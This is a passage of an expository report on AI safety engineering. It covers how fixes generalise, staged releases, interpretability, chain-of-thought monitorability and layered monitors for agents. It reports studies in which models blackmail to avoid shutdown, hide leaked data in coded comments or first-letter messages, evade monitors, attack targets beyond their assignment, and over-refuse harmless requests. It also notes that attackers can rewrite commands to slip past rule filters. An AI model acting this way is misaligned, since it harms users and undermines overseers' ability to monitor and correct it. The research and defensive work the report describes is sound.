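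The habit also spread to responses without the personality. Some of the models' own answers became training examples, so goblins in one round of training led to more in the next, which is positive feedback. OpenAI noticed an increase in November 2025 but did not find it alarming. It identified the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training, and GPT-5.5 acquired the same habit. The correction came too late for that model, as happens when a controller acts on old readings.

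Gradual changes are also easy to miss when developers compare each version only with the last. If a fault becomes 5% more common with each release, each increase may seem too small to matter, but after ten releases the fault is 63% more common. Comparing every version with a fixed reference, such as the fault rate in the first version, would reveal the trend.

Hendrycks notes that organisations with good safety records, such as those that run air traffic control, investigate near misses as well as accidents. Critics reply that these organisations were able to refine their methods because their technology hardly changed for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next.

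### Do fixes generalise?

A fix made after an incident is much more useful if it also prevents similar failures. Anthropic tested this after finding that Claude and other models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in 22% of runs across three such tests.

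| Added training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that discuss the ethical reasons | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the training with reasons | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice was the most efficient training data, needing only about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like scenarios. It was also the least like the tests, so its success is better evidence that the model learned something general. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

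Training a model on near-copies of a test it failed can hide the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the newer kinds of training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a narrow fix can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The developer can then no longer infer much from a good score about how the model behaves in other situations.

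The shared-bias problem appeared here too. The researchers got worse results when they selected training examples with the model that normally scores Claude's answers than when they used a specially instructed judge. They believe the scoring model shared Claude's poor judgment about how to behave in these scenarios.

These experiments used two model sizes from one company. A year after the blackmail findings, Lynch and colleagues reported that Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original tests, but they found four other kinds of failure in leading models from several companies. Their results show that other failures can remain after developers fix a known one, but not how common these failures are in practice, because the researchers searched for them deliberately.

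A fix can also reach too far. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested four methods that change the numbers inside a running model to make it refuse harmful requests. They started from requests that had already produced dangerous answers, then tried close variants and harmless requests with similar wording or structure. The results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, show the trade-off:

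| Repair method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not refused | Change in general test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 99% | — |
| AlphaSteer | 66% | 95% | −10.2 points |
| AdaSteer | 88% | 87% | −4.0 points |
| AST | 87% | 28% | −17.2 points |
| CAST | 59% | 77% | −0.5 points |

All four repairs generalised to many variants of the reported failures, but none was best on all three measures. CAST barely changed the general test score, yet the model refused nearly a quarter of the harmless requests. A developer who checked only the reported failure and the general score would have missed those refusals. AlphaSteer worked much better on a small Qwen model, where refusals of harmful requests rose from 40% to 93% and the model still accepted 94% of harmless ones.

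### Staged release and rollback

Despite these problems, developers already use one feedback loop that often works, the staged release. A company gives a new version to a small share of its users, measures the results, and then either expands the release or returns to the old version. Developers can return to the old version before they understand the fault, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o while still investigating what had gone wrong.

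Releasing a new version to a small share of users first works best for catching faults that are common and quick to appear. Suppose 1% of users receive the new version and hold a million conversations a day. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 appears about 100 times on the first day. A fault that affects one in ten million appears about once in ten days, so a short trial could easily miss it, and it would then occur about ten times a day after the full release.

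Rollback also brings back the old version's faults and, like a kill switch, cannot undo harm already done. A company therefore needs to make each release stage long enough for a serious fault to appear. In April 2025, OpenAI's update reached everyone by Friday, and the company recognised the problem by Sunday. Keeping the release small over the weekend would have exposed fewer people, but only if OpenAI had also checked more than the approval ratings that made the first trial seem successful.

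## Transparency: what operators can know about a learned model

A staged release reveals a fault only after it has affected some users. An operator who understood the system well enough could foresee the fault. Hendrycks's principle of transparency requires such understanding, which operators need to predict what the system will do, use it correctly and override it when necessary.

### Autopilot modes

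Pilots can lose this understanding even when every part of the aircraft works. In mode confusion, the pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose a pilot enters "33" to begin a descent. In one mode, the aircraft descends at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at a typical landing speed. In another, it descends at 3,300 feet a minute. A display that clearly shows the mode can prevent this mistake, even if the pilot doesn't know how the autopilot's software works.

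Language models can also switch behaviour for reasons their users don't notice, and nobody has a list of these modes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain code that generates random numbers. When the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", the model stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. The names do not affect what the code does, so a programmer using the model would have no reason to think they mattered.

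Three other kinds of openness may not give an operator this knowledge:

| Kind of openness | What it means | Why an operator may need more |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Security does not depend on keeping the mechanism secret | Anyone can download Gemma's weights, but nobody can work out its behaviour by reading billions of numbers |
| Public disclosure | A company publishes test results and incidents | The tests may not cover the operator's own task |
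| Explaining one output | Someone can find out why the model gave a particular answer | The same reason may not apply to the next request |

### Predicting a system from its parts

A pilot can rely on predictions made by the aircraft's engineers. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the researcher Steven Byrnes describes how engineers make such predictions. He used to work as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

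In his account, engineers first establish exactly what a device must do and under what conditions. They then build models that predict the device's performance from the tolerances of its components. Tests check these models as well as the device. A vibration test, for instance, produces many measurements, and any that differ from the prediction may reveal something the engineers had overlooked. This understanding lets them trust a device in conditions they cannot reproduce. The solar sensor worked on its first flight, although nobody could test it inside the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

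Byrnes argues that if an advanced AI founded and ran a company, nobody could specify in advance what it should do each day, because the AI's value would come from ideas that nobody had thought of. Even for a simple prohibition such as "don't break the law", nobody understands enough to show that the AI would obey it in new conditions.

One reader replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail in cold rain. Another reader pointed out that companies already do much of their safety work on chatbots by writing long specifications. This works reasonably well because developers can test a chatbot on requests much like those it will receive.

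Byrnes's argument is strongest where tests differ from real use, as they already do when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation by Apollo Research in which 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much Astra reasoned, included a statement by the model that it was being evaluated. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that the model was safe.

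### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to interpret. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the method then produces a graph of how the activations contributed to the output for a single prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the same task in several languages and found common components, but the signals those components used differed between languages. A graph for one prompt therefore may not show how the model processes another.

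In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method for describing a model's activations in ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method trains two copies of the model under study, one to write a description of an activation and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

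The method helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. The researchers then found training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. The descriptions also indicated that Claude suspected a blackmail scenario was a test, although it never wrote this in its reasoning.

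But an operator needs to predict behaviour, and a direct test of that gave a negative result. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Anthropic's method, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours like Gemma's mistake about random numbers. For each one, they edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. They showed another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 points or less.

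Some of these predictors could also use one of three interpretability tools, including Anthropic's. None of the tools improved predictions about either of the two models under study, whether the predictor was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The output of Anthropic's tool explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

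The same kinds of tools helped in earlier experiments where researchers trained a model to hide an unusual habit. Such a habit can show up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In the new test, the cause was already in the prompt, so detecting it added little. The test excluded tools that change a model's activations, and those might have done better. For now, the tools tested are more useful to a developer looking for clues about a fault than to an operator who wants to know what a model will do next.

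### The model's own written reasoning

The text that many models write before they answer, known as the chain of thought, takes less effort to examine. A person can read it without special tools, and another model can check large amounts of it. But it is useful only if it includes what influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model acknowledges it. In an experiment with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the answer did not, so someone who read only the answers would have missed it.

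The gap can be much larger for a single model. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints based on social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules.

Many operators can't read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives its customers only summaries, while Anthropic provides the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold the text, because competitors could use it to train their own models. A hospital or bank that can't see the full text therefore depends on the developer to monitor the model's reasoning.

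Hints test only one influence at a time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested more broadly whether models' explanations help others predict them. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

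gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain is 8/30, or 27%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information about every model.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved the car into the men.

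### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warned that this source of information might be fragile. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions it depends on. The recent evidence is mixed:

| Condition | Recent evidence |
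|---|---|
| The model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard tasks | GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models |
| People can read the text | Google DeepMind still considers the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon legible |
| The text reflects how the model reached its answer | Anthropic's tests show improvement in its more powerful models, but OpenAI found a decline in some scenarios with Astra |
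| A monitor can recognise harmful behaviour | Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to do so |
| The reasoning reveals more than the model's actions alone | In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw the reasoning still did substantially better |

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect Astra's misbehaviour from its reasoning. The main cause is that Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When it reasons at length, the difference from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly disappears. Even then, problems remain in some tests. In one set of medical questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion.

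Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. OpenAI found no sign that it can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little written reasoning. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors.

Astra's actions, by contrast, revealed more than its predecessor's, though sometimes because it was worse at hiding them rather than more honest. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures in a document. Astra hid them in conspicuous coded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods, such as forming a message from the first letters of lines.

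Developers could try to reverse the decline through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats informative reasoning as a training objective. Davies and Bearman warn that a model punished for writing about bad intentions may learn to hide them without changing its behaviour.

### Explanations from the system under inspection

A model's written reasoning, like its stated confidence, can rest on the same false belief as its decision, so it is not an independent check. In the hospital example, the reasoning would show why the agent deleted the backup, but a monitor would still have to look for the other copy to discover the mistake.

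People's explanations have a similar weakness. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which people gave plausible but false reasons for preferring one item over another.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting it than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about both, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings could be right. Even if a model knows more about itself than outsiders do, its explanation isn't independent evidence, since it may leave out or misstate what it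 knows.

The same problem arises when a language model describes another model's activations. Anthropic's tool for this has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model they describe. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model compared each claim in the descriptions with the text that the described model had been processing. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one example from a version that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the text gave the real name behind a stage name, but the description invented several others.

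Even so, another model could use the descriptions to answer 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense. When Lek and colleagues trained the tool on three models, false or unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. The training rewards any words that help the second copy reconstruct the activation, whether or not they are true. The check compared claims only with the text, so some unsupported claims might describe something the model was computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across several descriptions instead of trusting individual details.

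Other interpretability methods don't fully avoid the problem. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label features in circuit tracing, a task people used to do. Even simple probes that produce no text can make errors as correlated as those in models' written answers.

Researchers can get more independent evidence by checking an explanation against something the model did not write. Anthropic did this when it found the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. Karvonen and colleagues did it by renaming the inputs in the random-number code and counting the mistakes. A language model suggested which edits to try and could have missed the real cause, but it did not determine whether an edit changed the behaviour. A full investigation cost about one to two dollars. An operator could use the same method on typical requests before relying on a model, although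 it would reveal only the influences that someone thought to vary.

### Acting on what the monitor finds

An incomplete explanation can still expose misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of other models as they worked on programming tasks. The monitor was far better at detecting cheating when it read this reasoning than when it saw only the models' actions and outputs. GPT-4o effectively monitored a stronger model, so a monitor does not have to be as capable as the model it checks.

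A more serious case was a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman call it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running at the time. The company now monitors all of Astra's tool use, and its internal system alerts staff who can stop a task.

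Transparency prevents failures only if someone or something acts on the information. The UK's AI Security Institute examined runs of simulated hacking exercises in which the model Astra was especially likely to exceed its assignment. Astra's reasoning addressed the limits of the assignment in every run, but it often attacked targets outside them anyway. Clearer instructions helped much more than the visible reasoning alone. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

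Public disclosure is also useful only if someone has the power to act on it. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's monitorability had declined but released the model anyway, partly because its tests showed that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational damage may not be enough to make a company preserve readable reasoning.

A monitor also has to act before the harm occurs. At PocketOS, a person reading the agent's reasoning would have been too slow to stop the deletion. Software would have had to hold the request until a monitor or a person approved it.

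## Defense in depth: stacking unlike safeguards

A monitor that holds dangerous requests will sometimes approve one by mistake, so designers put other safeguards before and after it. Defense in depth means combining several layers of protection so that when one fails, the others can still prevent or limit the harm.

### Layers that do different jobs

Two cooling pumps are redundant because they do the same job, whereas layers of defense usually do different jobs. Suppose a hospital worries that its AI agent might delete patient records. Adding a second copy of the monitor that watches the agent would be redundancy. Removing the agent's permission to delete files and keeping a backup on a separate computer would be defense in depth. The two ideas overlap when safeguards do the same job by different methods, such as when a list of forbidden commands and a language model both check the agent's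 actions.

Hendrycks divides layers into preventative ones, which make an accident less likely, and protective ones, which reduce the harm if one happens. The Titanic had watertight compartments to keep it afloat but too few lifeboats, partly because its designers expected the boats to ferry passengers to another ship. For an agent, a monitor that blocks deletions is preventative. A 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect, like the one Railway added after the PocketOS incident, is protective. The delay helps whatever caused the mistaken deletion, whereas a second monitor might make the same mistake as the first.

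Engineers often picture defense in depth with James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice of cheese is a layer of defense, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident can happen only where the holes in every slice line up. A designer can add slices or make the holes smaller, but an extra slice helps less the more often its holes line up with those in the other slices.

### Three layers that each stop 90%

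Hendrycks illustrates the benefit with three layers for an AI system. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, which works 90% of the time. They also give it an "artificial conscience", which keeps it from harming people in pursuit of its goal but fails 10% of the time. AI watchdogs then catch 90% of misbehaviour. If each layer stops 90% of what reaches it, 1,000 harmful cases shrink to 100, then 10, then 1.

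This arithmetic is correct if each layer stops 90% of the cases that got past the earlier ones. But developers usually test each layer alone, on all kinds of harmful cases. The cases that reach the watchdogs have already got past the refusal training and the conscience, so they may be much harder than average. A watchdog that stops 90% of cases in testing can be expected to stop 90% of these only if the layers fail independently.

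Suppose that, as in Chen's formula for groups of models, a small share of harmful cases defeats every layer and the layers fail independently on the rest. In every row of this table, each layer still stops exactly 90% of harmful cases when tested alone:

| Share of cases that defeats every layer | Cases out of 1,000 that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 50 |
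| 10% | 100 |

Testing the three layers separately could not distinguish these situations. With a shared blind spot of 1%, the system lets through about ten times as many cases as the product rule predicts.

The example also assumes that all three layers defend against the same danger. Refusal training guards against harmful requests, but it does not help when the agent chooses a harmful way to carry out a harmless request. Only two layers guard against that danger, so even if they were independent, 1 case in 100 would get through. A designer has to count the layers separately for each danger.

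### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested whether different checks on an agent's actions fail independently. The test used 1,119 actions an agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a database. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block, 180 deserved only a warning, and 379 were harmless.

Five layers checked each action. One was a set of 174 fixed rules, each checking the action's text for a pattern of characters. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

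Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. They both missed the same 29 actions (5.2%), compared with about 6 (1.1%) expected if they had failed independently, so each caught only about half of the other's mistakes. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But only 7 actions (1.3%) got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

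Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*.

Here *P* is the joint miss rate, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, *g* is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two pairs work out as follows:

| Pair | *g* | *P* | *n* |
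|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 0.105 | 0.052 | −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119 | 0.0125 | −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.06 |

Two layers score 2 if they fail independently and 1 if they are equally accurate and always fail on the same cases. If their accuracy differs, the minimum is slightly higher (1.06 for the rules and Opus). The second judge therefore counted as about a third of an independent layer, and the rules counted as a whole one.

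Other pairs gave similar results. When Yang counted a request for human review as a miss, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers and let through 19 dangerous actions. The rules with a single judge let through 7 to 14, depending on the judge, and all five layers together let through two.

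Changing the developer again made little difference. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek for two of the three sets of actions, and pairing it with any other judge gave the equivalent of only 1.3 to 1.4 layers. This may be partly because some actions are hard for every judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang estimates that shared difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses.

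Layers that look very different can also fail together. Yang cites Alotaibi and colleagues, who measured defenses against prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The defenses included text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal numbers, but all of them depended on the same model. In all fifteen pairs of defenses the researchers could measure, failures were correlated, at 0.30 to 0.75.

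### Why a more accurate layer can add nothing

Companies usually report how accurate a safeguard is when tested alone, but Yang's data show why that figure is a poor guide to what the safeguard adds to a stack. The three Claude judges together let through 32 dangerous actions, again counting requests for review as misses. The table shows how many of those another layer would catch.

| Added layer | Share of all dangerous actions it misses alone | Catches out of the 32 |
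|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 13.9% | 28 |
| Fixed rules with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 |
| A simpler list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four judges when tested alone, but it caught fewer than half as many of the remaining actions as the rules did. The extra cloud rules reduced the rules' miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing the three judges had missed. Almost all of their new catches came from one set of actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

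The joint miss rate after adding a layer is

P(the others miss) × P(the new layer misses, given that the others miss).

Testing the new layer alone measures its miss rate over all dangerous actions. The cloud rules lowered that rate but left the miss rate on the 32 remaining actions unchanged. Yang tested only one such set and warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant. Low accuracy does not help either, since the list of 50 patterns caught only two of the 32.

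A layer's contribution can also depend on whether human reviewers are available. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review. If reviewers stop every action sent to them, GPT-5.5's miss rate falls from 9.8% to 1.4%. Under the same assumption, the Claude judges let through 26 actions, of which GPT-5.5 catches 21 and the rules catch 22. A company with no reviewers would therefore get much less from GPT-5.5 than one that has them.

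### Limits of the experiment

The rules' developers had tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and filled gaps that a second set exposed. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in those two sets, but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud accounts, software packages and other areas that the rules did not target. A layer like this may fail independently of a judge and still let through half of the dangerous actions that the judge misses.

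Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of them. The rules missed 431 and the judges between 336 and 407. The rules paired with one judge scored only about midway between complete overlap and independence, though still closer to independence than pairs of judges.

Even in the main experiment, Yang found no sign that the rules and judges tended to fail together but could not establish that they were independent. Seven joint misses are too few for a precise estimate of the joint miss rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang had set in advance how much dependence would still count as independence, and no pair of rules and judge passed that test.

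Nobody in the experiment tried to defeat the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can rewrite a command so that it matches none of them. That leaves only the judge to catch it, so the joint miss rate of 1.3% does not apply to such an attack.

Yang's pattern held when the models changed. He repeated the test with fixed model versions, and pairs of judges still overlapped heavily, while the rules still added nearly a full layer. Individual results did change a lot. An older version of Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for the newer one. The first run also showed that an operator may not know which model is guarding the system. Yang had requested Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of these the only sign of the switch was one field in the call records.

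### Alignment techniques that fail together

Developers also stack alignment techniques, which aim to make the model itself behave well. Nobody can yet measure how often these techniques would fail on future systems, so *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026; first posted October 2025) compares the conditions under which each might fail.

They consider seven conditions:

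- **High cost:** the technique makes a system so expensive or weak that developers avoid it.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** early in training, a model starts pretending to share people's goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other work together against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in many other areas.
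- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** the model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The table below summarises their verdicts on seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's ratings guide the training | All conditions except high cost and collusion |
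| AI feedback | A model rates the answers, using written principles | All except high cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except high cost |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except early deception, with high cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception and bad generalisation |
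| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | High cost, with capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a task among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result | High cost and bad generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share five conditions. All three use feedback to adjust a model that has learned most of its abilities from large amounts of text. Combining them therefore gives less protection than one would expect from three safeguards. They are also the cheapest of the seven.

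Dung and Mai want more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the only failure mode they clearly share is bad generalisation. They consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising, but think these may cost too much for companies in a race, so publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them. They also think bad generalisation deserves particular attention because it threatens six of the seven techniques. More generally, they think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails together with existing methods.

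### How far to trust the comparison

The table rests on the judgement of Dung and Mai, who call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. Four of its 49 entries also conflict with the paper's text. For instance, iterated amplification is marked in the table as not prone to early deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai warn in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting both, iterated amplification would have four failure conditions, twice as many as representation engineering. That weakens the argument for iterated amplification, which Dung and Mai recommend because it has so few.

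Some entries may also depend on which version of a technique a developer uses. Dung and Mai saw no evidence that representation engineering makes a model much less capable. But Canesse and colleagues tested repair methods that also change a model's internal activity, and the loss of capability ranged from almost none to very large.

This kind of table also cannot show how likely each condition is or how badly a technique would fail. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition may still fail on different cases. For example, if answers became hard to evaluate, human feedback and debate would both become less reliable, but debate might still expose some errors that raters overlook. Yang could count such cases directly, but Dung and Mai had to reason about systems that mostly do not exist.

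Dung and Mai's most credible finding is that the three feedback methods overlap. None of the inconsistent entries affects this finding, and the methods' common training process explains the overlap. The case for combining debate with representation engineering is much weaker. Debate's resistance to deception rests on mathematical results for idealised conditions, and Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model that had used debate.

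### False alarms and new ways to fail

Each layer that can block a dangerous action can also block a harmless one. In Yang's main experiment, Haiku raised false alarms on 18 of the 379 harmless actions, Opus on 16 and Sonnet on 4. A system that blocks any action flagged by at least one of the three would therefore block between 18 and 38 harmless actions, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Independent layers are less likely to all miss the same dangerous action, but together they block more harmless ones because each layer flags different harmless actions.

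These interruptions accumulate over a long task. If a layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 50 actions has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. With three such independent layers, the chance is 78%. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman points out that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that keep them from finishing their work, for example by propping open locked doors. Users of an agent may similarly switch off a layer that interrupts them too often.

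A new layer can also create a new way to fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but each engine can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft needs only one working engine, and on each flight every engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of causing a fatal fire. The chance of a crash falls from about 1% with one engine to 0.03% with two, then rises to 0.04% with four. Similarly, each additional judge that reads an agent's actions may also receive the passwords and private data in them, which adds another place they could leak from.

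### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding them could make the sites less secure. Each new guard might secretly work for the terrorists. Guards might also pay less attention because they expect others to notice a problem, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

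Norman suspects that inattention of this kind contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft in 2004. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but nobody noticed that switches were apparently upside down. Hendrycks warns that a careful operator may relax when technology seems to cover part of the job. A person who gives final approval to an agent's action may look less closely if three automated checks have already passed it. Srinivasan and colleagues observed a similar diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents.

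Managers can also cancel out the safety that a new layer provides by letting agents do more without supervision. Suppose a layer reduces the share of harmful actions that get through from 1% to 0.1%. If the company then lets its agents take 20 times as many unsupervised actions, twice as many harmful actions get through as before the layer was added.

### The reply to Sagan

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts these dangers but replies that Sagan has shown only that they are possible, not that extra guards do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on how quickly each guard becomes less effective as more are added. Sagan's example starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thinks a drop by a fixed fraction is more plausible. The table shows the chance that at least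 one guard stops an attack under each assumption.

| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Security collapses at six guards under Sagan's assumption, declines slowly under a 15% reduction, and keeps improving with up to ten guards under a 5% reduction. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which assumption is closest to reality. He added that a larger force can make each guard more effective, because a site with enough people can apply the two-person rule to critical tasks, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away.

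Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms separately. Adding guards backfired when it made infiltration more likely. Inattention wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse, while overconfidence alone did not cause security to backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that managers become less able to supervise guards as the force grows.

Other engineers also see extra protection more favourably than Sagan does. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thinks Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) note that adding a redundant part generally makes a system less likely to fail, at some cost.

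Bunn proposes measuring the effect in exercises where mock attackers try to break into a site. A company could test its AI safeguards similarly by planting simulated dangerous actions among an agent's ordinary ones, without telling the usual reviewers which ones are tests. Running the exercise with and without a proposed layer would show how many more dangerous actions the whole system stops, how many more harmless ones it blocks, and whether the reviewers become less careful.

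## Safeguards that are not learned models

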